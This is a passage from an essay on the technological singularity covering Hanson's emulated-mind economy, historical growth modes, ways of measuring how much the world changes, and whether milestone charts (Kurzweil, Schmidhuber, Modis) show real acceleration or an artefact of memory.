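Hutter concluded that an intelligence explosion "might be unobservable" because insiders would speed up along with their surroundings, so progress would seem normal to them. Outsiders would no longer be able to tell that what they were watching was intelligence.

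### Could the insiders really miss it?

The conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because Hutter's outsiders would still see a "massive but incomprehensible transformation of matter", which people would be very unlikely to overlook. They would also have seen the early stages, when the machines first overtook them and were still willing to talk. From this, they could infer that the machines were continuing to get more intelligent, though they could not check.

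What insiders experience depends heavily on whether everything speeds up together. Hutter called his cases caricatures and expected a real virtual world to contain a mixture of faster and slower minds, but he thought his conclusion would still hold. It holds less well for insiders than for outsiders, because in a mixed society anyone whose mind speeds up will find that her slower neighbours take longer to answer.

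Fast digital minds would also have to wait for physical processes that they cannot speed up. If a drug trial on human patients takes two years, researchers running at 1,000 times human speed would experience it as 2,000 years. They would experience a human pregnancy as 750 years. Yudkowsky's scenario depends on robots with faster hands and sensors, which would help with some experiments but would not make trees grow faster.

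*Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, an essay on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, points out that even light seems slower as a mind speeds up. At 1,000 times human speed, light travels only 300 kilometres in a subjective second, and a message from London to New York takes at least 19 subjective seconds to arrive. At a million times human speed, the same message takes over five subjective hours. Insiders whose computers were in different cities could therefore detect a speed-up by timing messages between them, even without a window onto the outside world.

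The speed-up would be completely undetectable from inside a digital world only if that world were sealed off from the physical one. But a sealed world could not cause a singularity, because somebody has to build the faster computers. In Hutter's account, the insiders send designs to factories in the physical world, and they could hardly do that without noticing how long the factories took.

The insiders could also test whether they had become more intelligent, not just faster. They could retry problems they had once failed to solve, or run a saved copy of an earlier self and compare its answers with their own. They would probably know that they were living through something extraordinary. But they might not feel hurried, because the pace of change a mind experiences depends on how fast it thinks as well as how fast events happen.

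### The Age of Em

Robin Hanson, the economist who had gathered comments on Vinge's idea in 1998, worked out what such a society might be like. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he noted that the Earth would feel bigger and interest rates would seem lower to a fast uploaded mind. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he assumed that engineers would learn to scan human brains and emulate them on computers before anyone wrote software with human-level ability from scratch. He called these emulations "ems". His assumption looks much less likely in 2026, when AI systems that aren't copies of human brains already do a good deal of skilled work, but his arithmetic about time applies to any minds that run fast.

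Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two of calendar time. The typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed, so one that ran throughout the era would experience one or two thousand years. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he estimated that the em economy would double roughly every month, compared with every 15 years for today's economy. Humans would see it double twelve times in a year, growing more than 4,000-fold. But a month is about 83 subjective years for the typical em, so it would see the economy double about once in a long human lifetime. Growth would be about 0.8% per subjective year, while people today are used to nearly 5% a year on Hanson's figures. In his TED talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson said the world around a typical em would seem to change more slowly than ours does to us.

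Even during the fastest economic growth in history, ems might feel that little is changing, depending on how fast they run. If the economy doubled every month, an em running at 180 times human speed would see it double every 15 subjective years, about as often as people do now. A slower em would experience faster change than we do, and one running at human speed would see the economy double every month, as humans would.

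An em who finds the world too fast can also pay for more hardware and speed up until the world seems calmer. The cost rises roughly in proportion to speed, so not all ems could afford this. Hanson expects the jobs of ems who run slower than the typical speed to change before their careers end.

Hanson told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that an em's useful career might last a subjective century, after which it would retire to a slower speed. At the typical em speed, a century passes in a little over five weeks of human time. While a human was away for the summer, the em workers she knew and their replacements could all retire.

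Most ems would live through far less of the era than this. Hanson expects most of them to be "spurs", copies that an em makes at the start of a working day and that end or retire within a few hours. A task that feels an hour long to a spur takes less than four seconds of calendar time. But a spur starts with all the memories of the em it was copied from, so it would feel as if it had a long past.

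In his talk, Hanson described an em plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for 20 years. Every day, a thousand copies of him each did a two-hour job, and only one of them went on to the next day. Across all the copies, the plumber has spent well over 99% of his time working, but he remembers a life of leisure. He could remember it that way even if he knew exactly how the arrangement works.

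Much of what ems would find normal would seem strange to people today. They would live mostly in virtual reality, might work 12 hours in a subjective day, and would earn barely enough to pay for the hardware they run on. Hanson expects them to think of a spur's end as something they will not remember, rather than as a death. Other things would be familiar because ems would inherit mostly the same range of desires as humans, as he told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*. He argues that em lives would differ from ours about as much as ours differ from those of farmers and foragers, and that most ems would think it good to be an em.

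Ems could still know their place in history. They would have records of the human era, and Hanson expects ems who remember that era to form a distinct group from those who don't.

Hanson also says that human lives would not change greatly, which is hard to accept because he expects humans to lose all their wages. People with investments would grow rich very fast, but many people own little besides their ability to work, and he warns that they could starve unless they had arranged insurance or sharing beforehand. Humans might keep the same bodies and habits and live far from the crowded em cities, but those who permanently lost their jobs would still notice that something had changed.

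She might have had little warning. Hanson thinks the transition could take as little as five years once it began. People could see it coming if cheap computers were the last technology needed, but it could surprise them if the last step was understanding how brain cells work.

Humans would also face the technology that the ems produced. Solomonoff pictured a single year that brought as much as the previous hundred, with relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving together. A person might need years to understand any one of them. In a talk on human life after human-level AI, the economist Tyler Cowen doubted that people would let their world change so fast. He argued that human bottlenecks are slow, and that society would not rebuild everything in two years even if it could. If so, humans might know of a century's worth of inventions but have only a few of them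 at home.

The difference in speed could be dangerous as well as confusing. The economist Bryan Caplan pointed out (Econlib, 2016) that ems would live through years in a single day, so a small risk of conflict with humans in each em generation would quickly add up. Two calendar years contain about 80 em generations of 25 subjective years each. If each generation had a 1% chance of starting a war with humans, the chance of at least one war would be about 55%. Humans would have reason to worry about the next month even if the ems had kept the peace for centuries of subjective time.

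### What if improvements get harder?

Hanson does not think faster minds would set off Yudkowsky's series. In *The Age of Em*, the economy grows quickly mainly because factories can make workers as fast as they make other equipment. The speed of the ems adds little. In the 1998 discussion, he argued that faster thinking makes some kinds of production cheaper, which raises output once but need not make it grow faster afterwards. He also expected improvements to get harder, because people make the easy ones first. Schools, for example, teach the most valuable ideas early, and later years of study add less. Computers had in effect made engineers much smarter for decades, yet Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had not sped up.

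Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry kept adding labour and money as the productivity of its research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would face the same decline, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them. Even a small decline in productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

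But the researchers' speed compounds too, and the outcome depends on whether it grows faster than the difficulty of the work. Suppose that each doubling of computing speed takes *k* times as much subjective work as the last. In the version of Yudkowsky's series where new hardware arrives in steps, the doublings take 2, 2*k*, 2*k*² and so on in subjective years. Because the minds run twice as fast after each doubling, the calendar years are 2, 2(*k*/2), 2(*k*/2)² and so on. If *k* is less than 2, the calendar total is still finite, at 4/(2 − *k*) years.

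With *k* = 1.5, for example, the first four doublings take the insiders 2, 3, 4.5 and 6.75 years, so they would conclude that progress was slowing down. By the calendar, the same doublings take about 2, 1.5, 1.1 and 0.8 years, and the outsiders would see progress speeding up towards a finish date eight years after the start. If *k* is exactly 2, each doubling takes two calendar years and there is no finish date. If *k* is above 2, progress slows for both groups.

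Thorstad's figures for Moore's law suggest a *k* well below 2. An eighteenfold fall over about 21 doublings means each doubling took roughly 14% more effort than the one before. With *k* = 1.14, the series ends after about four years and eight months instead of four years. That is a short delay, but returns could diminish much faster as chips approached physical limits. Thorstad acknowledges that some models used to argue for a singularity already allow for research getting harder.

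His other objection, that growth runs into bottlenecks, is more damaging to the series. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps can go faster but the rest cannot, the whole algorithm can never run more than ten times as fast. Suppose the same is true of the work of doubling computing speed, because a tenth of it is waiting for factories or experiments that can't be sped up. Then each doubling takes at least a tenth of two years, or about ten weeks, and the series no longer has a finish date. Outsiders would still see computers double in speed every ten weeks or so, far faster than in the past and too fast for them to follow. But insiders running at 1,000 times human speed would wait about 200 subjective years for each doubling, and the wait would get longer every time they sped up, so progress would seem to them to have almost stopped.

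Yudkowsky accepted much of this. When Hanson objected in the comments on the 2008 essay that the model left out what even simple growth models include, Yudkowsky replied that most AIs would not take off. He wrote that a process that feeds on its own output can "bottleneck for a billion years" if that output is flat or limited. The finish date and the insiders' sense of steady progress therefore both depend on every necessary part of the work speeding up.

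### Is anyone there to experience it?

All of this assumes that digital minds have experiences. Hutter was confident that they would, and thought any sufficiently high intelligence would be conscious. Hanson set the question aside in his TED talk. In his 1994 essay, he had argued that an upload must act as though it feels, because it acts like the brain it came from, so many people would believe that it does. In his Econlib critique, Caplan asked why a mere simulation would be conscious at all. If it is not, the em era's thousands of subjective years are only a count of computing steps that no em experiences. Humans would still experience losing their jobs within a few years.

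## How can we measure how much the world has changed?

Hutter asked whether an intelligence explosion would really have happened if neither insiders nor outsiders experienced it. It would have if change is measured by computing power, but not if it is measured by how astonished people are. Writers on the singularity use both kinds of measure, which can give opposite results for the same period.

### Growth modes

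Robin Hanson measures change by world output, the market value of everything people produce in a year. According to the research funder Open Philanthropy, he was the first to study output, not just population, over such a long span of human history.

Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so the economic historian Brad DeLong estimated it from population. He assumed that most people lived close to subsistence, so twice as many people produced about twice as much. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) replaced DeLong's oldest figures with newer ones based partly on genetic evidence, and fitted curves to 54 data points spanning two million years. He concluded that output had grown exponentially at three very different rates, as people lived by foraging, then farming, then industry.

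The doubling times in this table are Hanson's rounded figures from *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), where he argued that the switches to farming and to industry should both be called "singularities".

| Way of life | Output doubles every | Growth in a 75-year life | Time to grow 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 0.02% | 1.25 million years |
| Farming | 900 years | 6% | 4,500 years |
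| Industry | 15 years | 32-fold | 75 years |
| Hanson's possible next mode | a week to a month | – | 5 weeks to 5 months |

No forager could have noticed economic growth. A farmer with perfect records of world output would have seen it rise by 6% in her lifetime, and a single bad harvest could have reduced output by more than that.

Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. If another such change sped growth up by a similar factor, the economy's doubling time would fall from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson gives a range of a week to a month, which is roughly the result if industry's true doubling time is 6.3 years. That figure comes from the fit he prefers in his paper, which treats today's economy as still partway through a long changeover to industry.

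The paper contains another fit, which simply adds the exponentials together, as if farms and factories grew side by side without affecting each other. Industry took over too gradually for this to work well, so Hanson needed an extra mode, doubling every 58 years, that he found hard to interpret. In his preferred fit, an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* combine as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

A large *a* makes output switch suddenly to whichever mode is bigger, while an *a* close to zero blends them slowly. The best-fitting values were 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. Hanson argues that the switches differed because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, while farming and industry helped each other.

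Both fits match the data about equally well, but they give different doubling times for a possible next growth mode. The preferred fit gives around two weeks, while the simple sum allows anything from about two and a half weeks to four years. Hanson also fitted each of them to the data up to 1900 and forecast growth over the next century. The simple sum gave 35-fold growth and the preferred fit 22-fold, and output actually grew 37-fold. The simple sum's better forecast and the tiny number of earlier switches between modes are both reasons to be careful with the two-week figure. In the abstract of another version of the paper, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

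Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that continuous acceleration could explain why modern growth is so much faster, without dividing history into modes. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports a very crude plot of output against doubling time on which the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on the earlier trend. Continuous acceleration would give people more warning, because they could watch the doubling time shrink for centuries, whereas with modes it barely changes for generations and then falls sharply.

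Hanson gave an example in which a new mode of economic growth first appears in 2041. Growth that year is 6% faster than usual, which would raise it from about 4.7% to 5.0%, and most people would think it was just a good year. Within six years, the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

World output leaves out most of what people would call change. Hanson noted that no single technology had much visible effect on it between 1950 and 2003, a period that included the contraceptive pill, cheap air travel and the personal computer. The economics blog Facts and Other Stubborn Things objected in 2010 that he was counting only what people now treat as commodities. People in a medieval town that spent a century building a cathedral may have valued it far more than its market price would suggest. If so, the farming era was less poor than it looks on Hanson's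 scale, though probably still poorer than ours.

### Welfare before and after industry

Output can also grow without anyone living better. Luke Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), listed seven aspects of human welfare and looked for figures going back to 1000 BC. He found usable ones for five aspects, which gave him six indicators:

- life expectancy at birth
- output per person
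- the share of people in extreme poverty
- the energy each person uses, including food
- war-making capacity, as a stand-in for technology in general
- the share of people living in a democracy

All six were nearly flat for well over two thousand years compared with what came later, then changed direction sharply soon after 1800. Life expectancy had varied by perhaps five years before industrialization, and by 2000 it was about 36 years higher than its pre-industrial peak. Output per person, in 1990 dollars, stayed between about $90 and $200 until 1800, then reached $300 by 1850, $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000.

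Muehlhauser had no usable figures for subjective well-being or social well-being (which covers things like trust and the quality of relationships). Surveys of happiness go back only a few decades. His comparison therefore doesn't cover how people felt or how they got on with one another, which is what the continuity view is about.

It also ranks events very differently from the people who lived through them. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed nearly a tenth of the world's population in eight years. Everyone it reached noticed, but it had no lasting effect on the long-run trends. A universal cure for cancer would be huge news, but it would add only 2.83 years to American life expectancy. By contrast, the first fifty years of the largest change on record raised output per person by about 0.8% a year.

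The flat part of the graph is partly due to the choice of indicator. If a better plough doubles a village's harvest and its population then doubles, output per person returns to where it started. In a post, DeLong quotes the journalist Matthew Yglesias making this point, and another writer who thinks each step from hunting to herding to settled farming was a far greater change than the Industrial Revolution. Hanson's measure, total output, reflects the extra villagers but not the change in how they live.

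The historian Ian Morris, who made the estimates of energy and war-making capacity, argues in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run* (2022) that every definition of prosperity ultimately depends on energy. But measuring energy use leaves out how efficiently people use it. A candle burns at around 80 watts and gives about a sixtieth of the light of a 10-watt LED bulb, so a family that replaced the candle with the bulb would appear to have become poorer by this measure.

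Muehlhauser calls a change "transformative" if it is as large as the one that followed the Industrial Revolution. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, had similarly defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition avoids arguments about what intelligence is or whether a machine has it, but people can apply it with confidence only once the consequences have arrived. On Muehlhauser's figures, somebody living in 1830 would have had very little evidence that a transformation was under way. Other researchers call growth "explosive" if world output rises by more than 30% a year. At 30%, output doubles about every 2.6 years, so statisticians could confirm the change fairly quickly.

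### Measuring change by shock

Hanson's 2008 article opens with a different measure of change, how much it would amaze people. It claims that our economy would stupefy a Roman merchant as much as Rome's would have confounded a caveman, and that our grandchildren's economy would similarly amaze us. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson called this "a bit too bold" in substance, since his last draft had said only that it "might". Amazement is subjective, and data on output can't show how much of it there would be.

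In *Future Shock* (1970), the writer Alvin Toffler argued that people suffer something close to an illness when they go through too much change in too short a time, whatever the changes are. You On AI Encyclopedia's entry on *Future Shock* lists the symptoms as anxiety, disorientation, irrational decisions, withdrawal and aggression. These symptoms are hard to use as a measure of change, because people can be anxious for many other reasons, and those who cope well with rapid change would not show them.

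Knowledge at Wharton contrasts Toffler's "fire storm of change" with the work of the economist Robert Gordon, who thinks the great transformation of American life ended in 1970, the year *Future Shock* came out. Toffler and Gordon could both be right, because Toffler's older readers had lived through the fastest period of productivity growth in American history and may have been worn out by it just as it ended.

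Yudkowsky's Future Shock Levels (1999) classify people, rather than periods, by the highest level of technology they can contemplate calmly. The levels run from 0, the technology of everyday life, to 4, which includes superhuman intelligence and the singularity. According to Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, you have probably picked the right level if the lower ones seem boring and the higher ones look flaky.

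In an October 2000 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky complained that nearly everyone was using the scale to describe what fascinated them, when he had meant it to measure what no longer shocked them. He joked that New Agers were at about level minus three by his standard, because pyramids could still impress them.

A person can be calm about an idea without believing it or knowing much about it. The essay *Shock Levels are Point Estimates* argues that most of the shock level scale exists only because futurists each picture a single future. If they considered many futures, an ignorant futurist would rate some impossible technologies as likely and some possible ones as unlikely, and nobody could rank people by how much technology they expected. The essay makes an exception for level 4, which depends on one powerful technology rather than a long list. The Foresight Institute noted that careful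 wording can move people up the scale, so a person's measured level depends partly on who explains the technology.

Someone at level 4 might watch a singularity begin without turning a hair, and know exactly what it was.

### How far to die of shock?

In a 2015 essay that Gizmodo republished, the blogger Tim Urban proposed measuring change by how far into the future a person would have to travel to die of shock. He thought a man from 1750 might die if he saw the cars, phones and video calls of 2015. Someone from 1500 who was brought to 1750 would be impressed but would survive. Urban thought a visitor to 1750 would have to come from about 12,000 BC, before farming and cities, to die of shock. A visitor to 12,000 BC would have to come from more than 100,000 years earlier and never have seen fire or heard language.

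Urban defined a "Die Progress Unit" as the amount of change that would shock a time traveller to death. He estimated that one unit took over 100,000 years among foragers, about 12,000 years after farming began, and about 265 years up to 2015. Following Kurzweil, he suggested that the next might take only a couple of decades, so 2030 could astonish people from 2015 as much as 2015 would astonish someone from 1750.

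Knowledge at Wharton reported a talk in which Urban used George Washington as the traveller. The unit is partly a joke, and nobody can run the experiment. Urban chose each interval by imagining how the visitor would react, then treated the shrinking intervals as evidence that progress is speeding up. Lists of historical milestones have a similar weakness, because somebody has to choose what to include.

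The unit also tracks economic output poorly. At Hanson's rate for foragers, the economy grew by about a third in 100,000 years. Between 1800 and 2000 it grew roughly 200-fold. Urban counts the 100,000 years as about one unit and the two centuries as less than one. That may be reasonable, since language could shock a visitor more than any number of factories, but the mismatch means nobody can convert one scale into the other.

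### One house at three dates

We can try both kinds of measure on Gordon's comparisons of American homes. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, he argued that daily life changed more between 1870 and 1970 than in any other century. *The end of economic growth* (Gordon, 2016), an extract from the book, gives the 1870 and 1940 figures used in much of this table. The percentages are for city homes.

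| | 1870 | 1940 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | candles and oil lamps | electricity in nearly all | electricity |
| Water | carried in by pail | piped to 94% | piped |
| Toilet | outdoors | indoor flush toilet in over 80% | indoor flush toilet |
| Heating | open hearth or stove | central heating in 58% | central heating, often cooling too |
| Keeping food cold | ice, if any | refrigerator in 56% | refrigerator and freezer |
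| Contact with others | visits and letters | telephone in many | smartphone and internet |
| US life expectancy at birth | 45 | about 63 | about 79 |
| US output per hour worked (1870 = 1) | 1 | 4.2 | 25 |

The last row uses Gordon's average growth rates for output per hour, which were 1.8% a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.8% from 1920 to 1970 and 1.7% after that, and assumes that the last rate has continued. Output per hour grew about fourfold in the 70 years to 1940 and about sixfold in the 86 years since, which is roughly 2% a year in both periods. Life expectancy rose by about 18 years in the first period and about 16 in the second. The two periods look much alike on these objective measures.

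A visitor would find the homes of 1870 and 1940 very different. In 1870, some people bathed once a month because it meant hauling water and heating it over a fire. A column on Gordon's book in The Japan Times (2016) pointed out that households then spent almost all their money on food, clothing and shelter. Krugman (2016), reviewing the book, thought that a person of today could walk into a 1940s flat and find it basically functional. She would be annoyed to have no television or internet, but not disgusted. City people in 1940 who saw homes like those of 1870 were horrified. The economist Larry Summers, whom David Henderson quotes on Econlib, said that his grandmother would have been lost in her girlhood home, while he would miss relatively little in his own childhood home.

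Henderson disagreed, and listed what he would miss if he lived again in the Manitoba house he left in 1967. It had one bathroom, no dryer and no dishwasher. His family had few fresh vegetables in winter and made at most ten long-distance calls a year. But his list contains more conveniences than necessities, which partly supports Summers.

These visitors all travel to the past, so they notice what is missing. Urban's travel to the future and notice what is new. Someone from 1940 would know how to use a modern bath and refrigerator, but she might be astounded by a phone that shows her sister's face from another continent and can hold a conversation itself. Even if Gordon is right that progress since 1970 has been concentrated in entertainment, communications and computing, a visitor to the future might still get a severe shock.

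Which technologies people would miss also changes as they come to depend on new ones. In 2000, Gordon asked whether people would rather have indoor plumbing or the internet, and thought the answer was obviously plumbing. Gwern, in *Plumbing vs Internet, Revisited*, agreed at the time. By 2005 he would probably have chosen the internet, by 2010 he had no doubt, and by 2025, he writes, nobody remembered the question. He quotes Kevin Kelly, who stayed with farmers in Yunnan, China, who had mobile phones and social media accounts but no toilets or running water. Many of them could have afforded to build an outhouse, so they were choosing to live this way.

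Gwern was imagining life without the internet while everyone else still had it. A person sent back to 1940 would have an easier time without it, because shops, banks and employers would not expect her to be online.

### Visitors and residents

In Krugman's example, city people in 1940 could see an 1870-style home by travelling to the rural South, where the people who lived in it found it ordinary. The visitors' horror measured the gap between two ways of living, which would have been just as wide if neither had changed for a century. A time traveller's shock likewise measures how much life differed between two dates. It cannot show how fast things changed in between, or whether the people living through the changes were startled.

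Residents experience the same change in small steps. Between 1870 and 1940, a family might have got a tap one year, electric light ten years later and a refrigerator long after that. The neighbours often had each thing first, so it was already familiar when the family got it. Manufacturers also make new things resemble old ones, such as the "desktops", "files" and "folders" on early office computers. The writer Venkatesh Rao uses the term "Manufactured Normalcy Field" for the general effect that makes the future feel normal as it arrives.

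Suppose, purely for illustration, that people's sense of what is normal is always five years out of date. If output per hour grows by 2% a year, it will stay only about 10% higher than they expect for as long as that growth rate continues. Someone who left this economy in 1870 and came back in 1940 would be 70 years out of date and would find that output per hour had quadrupled. The same fourfold increase would have happened around a person who stayed, but that person's expectations would only ever have been about five years behind.

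So a change could be large enough to kill Urban's traveller without shocking any resident, but only if it came slowly enough. If output doubled every year, people who were five years out of date would find the world 32 times as productive as they expected, much like the traveller. In his 2008 article, Hanson estimated that a transition as gradual as the Industrial Revolution would reach that pace within three years of first standing out from normal fluctuations. Toffler was at least right that whether change overwhelms residents depends on how fast it happens compared with how fast they can adjust, not on how much changes in total.

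A woman born in 1870 would have been used to tap water by 1940, but she could still have told her grandchildren about carrying it in pails. She could make the time traveller's comparison from memory. Urban's man from 1750 skipped more than three lifetimes, so nobody alive in 2015 could remember his world. If the next change of that size took only twenty years, most adults would remember life before it.

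## Does history only seem to speed up because of how we remember it?

A woman who once carried water in pails can compare that with turning on a tap. Nobody can remember life before and after a change that took longer than a lifetime, so people who argue that history is accelerating usually rely on lists of milestones, such as farming, writing, printing and the computer. On most of these lists, the gaps between milestones shrink towards the present. This may be because important events really did come faster, or because people remember more of the recent ones.

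### Two lists that converge

The best-known list is the "Countdown to Singularity" chart in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). It runs from the origin of life, through the first mammals and spoken language, to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the number of years by ten. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the first life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points in between lie close to a straight line.

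Kurzweil's notes to the chart cite scientific papers for many of the dates, but the difficulty is in choosing which events to include. He argued that the line did not depend on his selection. He plotted fifteen lists together, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and got a thicker band with the same slope. He also plotted 28 milestones that the physicist Theodore Modis had distilled from thirteen sources.

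The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, began with computing. The first mechanical calculator dates from 1623, and Charles Babbage conceived a programmable computer about two centuries later. Working program-controlled computers came a century after that, and the World Wide Web another half century later. If the intervals kept halving, the next breakthrough would come by 2015, and the intervals would shrink toward zero between 2030 and 2040.

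Schmidhuber then found the same halving in the whole of human history. He called the end point Ω, set it at 2040, and measured time before it in lifetimes of 80 years. The last two rows of this table come from a second version, his *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007).

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Approximate date | Some of Schmidhuber's milestones |
|---|---|---|
| 512 (2^9) | 38,900 BC | modern humans spread from Africa |
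| 256 | 18,400 BC | bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BC | farming, permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3100 BC | writing, first high civilisations |
| 32 | 500 BC | Greek democracy and science, major Asian religions |
| 16 | AD 760 | printing in China, spread of Islamic science |
| 8 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, guns, European printing, Reformation |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | combustion engines, cheap electricity, germ theory |
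| 1 | 1960 | commercial computers, spacecraft, structure of DNA |
| 1/2 | 2000 | personal computers, World Wide Web |
| 1/4 | 2020 | many computers with more raw power than a brain |
| 1/8 | 2030 | perhaps runaway self-improving machines |

Schmidhuber allowed each date an error of not much more than 10%. For the date eight lifetimes before 2040, that is about 64 years either way, or roughly 1336 to 1464. European printing falls just inside that range, but the Reformation began too late, in 1517, and the Mongol Empire was at its largest too early, in the late thirteenth century.

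### How memory could produce the pattern

Schmidhuber advised readers to be skeptical of his list. He was born in 1963, very much wanted to see Ω, and did not expect to live long past 2040, so he had a motive for finding patterns that placed Ω within his lifetime. He also raised a more general doubt, that such lists might "just reflect the human way of allocating memory space to past events". Perhaps individuals and history books both give equal space to periods that double in length the further back they go.

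Suppose history never speeds up, one important event happens every ten years, and people remember four events from each of Schmidhuber's periods.

| Lifetimes ago | Years ago | Events that happened | Events people remember | Average gap between remembered events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | 320–640 | 32 | 4 | 80 years |
| 2 to 4 | 160–320 | 16 | 4 | 40 years |
| 1 to 2 | 80–160 | 8 | 4 | 20 years |
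| 1/2 to 1 | 40–80 | 4 | 4 | 10 years |

The gaps between remembered events halve from each period to the next, although the gaps between actual events never change. Anyone who knew only the remembered events would conclude that history was about to converge. A century later, people would have forgotten many of these events and added newer ones, so history would seem to converge on their own time instead. Schmidhuber thought this might explain why so many people in successive ages have prophesied that the end was near.

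The period from 20 to 40 years ago contains only two events of the usual importance, so anyone who wanted four would have to include some less important ones. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis recalls a woman telling him that he should have made Facebook a milestone because it was just as important as the internet. He wondered whether people in a thousand years would know what either was.

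The same rule also produces Kurzweil's straight line, as the blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) showed. Suppose a compiler spaces events evenly along a timeline marked 10, 100 and 1,000 years ago. Each event is then some fixed multiple, *r*, as old as the one that followed it. If an event happened *t* years ago, the next happened *t*/*r* years ago, and the gap between them is

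t − t/r = (1 − 1/r)t.

The gap is always the same fraction of the event's age (half, when *r* = 2), which gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A compiler can produce this pattern without intending to, because someone who wants to cover billions of years and still include things readers know will naturally choose more closely spaced events towards the present.

Schmidhuber imagined a historian doing this in 1525. Printing with movable type had reached Europe around 1444. Columbus arrived in America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, the next ones would be 12, 6 and 3 years. All the remaining intervals would add up to 24 years, so history would converge around 1540. The historian could have supported this date with other recent events that seemed important then but that hardly anyone remembers now.

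Later compilers have even combined some of his three main events. Schmidhuber's own list puts printing and the Reformation in one entry, along with the Mongols and gunpowder. Modis combines printing and the discovery of the New World into one milestone.

### Extending the line

In 2005 Kevin Drum, who wrote for the *Washington Monthly*, noticed that Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the present. He extended the line to the previous month, found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart, and asked, "So what happened?" The personal computer was roughly 30 years old, and the next event had come 14 years after it, a gap of nearly half its age. At that ratio, a two-week-old invention should have had a successor within a week of its appearance.

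Kurzweil objected, in an email that Drum added to his post, that nobody can validly extend a line on a log-log plot. The horizontal axis measures time before the present, so equal steps along it go from 100 years ago to 10, to one, and then to about five weeks. The axis never reaches the present or the future, however far someone extends it. A forecaster needs ordinary calendar time on that axis. The forecaster must also check that the growth will not level off, as Kurzweil told Kelly the following year. He said the log-log charts showed only that change had accelerated in the past.

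He was right about the axis, but his answer means the chart is not a countdown. The gaps on it shrink to zero at whatever date the compiler counts back from, so it doesn't support Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045.

Kelly was using Drum's version when he imagined Franklin finding a singularity in 1800. He claimed that any log-log graph of this kind will show a singularity at the present, which is too strong. The appendix to Modis's *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024) dates the Industrial Revolution, averaged with the political revolutions of the time, to about 1777. That milestone was 23 years old in 1800, so on Kurzweil's line the next should have followed it within about 12 years, but the next one on Modis's list came around 1900. Franklin could have kept his line straight only by including events that later compilers left out. He might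 well have done so, but then his choice of events, not the log-log axes, would have produced the convergence.

### Do independent lists help?

The strongest evidence for the lists comes from Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. He took Modis's milestones and turned each gap into a rate, so that a gap of 100 years became a hundredth of a milestone per year. The rates closely fitted the hyperbola

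rate = 2.054/(2029 − t),

where *t* is the calendar year. The fit accounted for 99.9% of the variation. The physicist Alexander Panov had compiled another list in Moscow, from different sources and without knowing about Modis's, and his pointed to 2027. Both dates are close to the one that von Foerster's group got from population. Korotayev sees this as evidence of a real regularity stretching over billions of years, though he expects change to slow down after the singular date instead of running away.

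A constant of about 2 means that each gap is roughly half the time left until 2029. This is Schmidhuber's halving again. The memory rule predicts the same pattern, but with the time measured to the compiler's own day instead of 2029. For an event 10,000 years ago, measuring to 2029 instead of 2000 changes the interval by about 0.3%, much less than the uncertainty in the date. Only the last few milestones can distinguish the two explanations, and their lasting importance is the hardest to judge.

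Panov and Modis worked independently, but both looked back from about the year 2000. Schmidhuber made a similar objection to Kurzweil, whose lists of events all came from contemporary historians. Lists from different centuries would be a better test. If the acceleration is real, lists compiled in 1600, 1800 and 2000 should all show history converging on roughly the same future date. If it comes from how we remember history, each list should show it converging close to the date the list was compiled.

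The lists also cover narrower subjects, closer to the person choosing the events, as they approach the present. Modis starts with the universe, the Milky Way and life on Earth, then turns to mammals, primates and the human line, and ends mostly with Western science and technology. Modis acknowledges that this is history from a human point of view. In a history of beetles, the most important events might have happened hundreds of millions of years ago.

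Compilers can favour their own interests too. When Schmidhuber (2012) updated his paper, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello replied that he had "tendentiously picked" advances to suit the kind of AI he pursued. The criticism was partly fair, since his original list had included a mathematical theory of universal AI, his own field. But they also named IBM's question-answering system Watson as the greatest AI achievement of the new millennium, "without question". In 2026 few people would choose Watson, and the leading AI systems run on neural networks, which the three had dismissed.

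### Modis's answer

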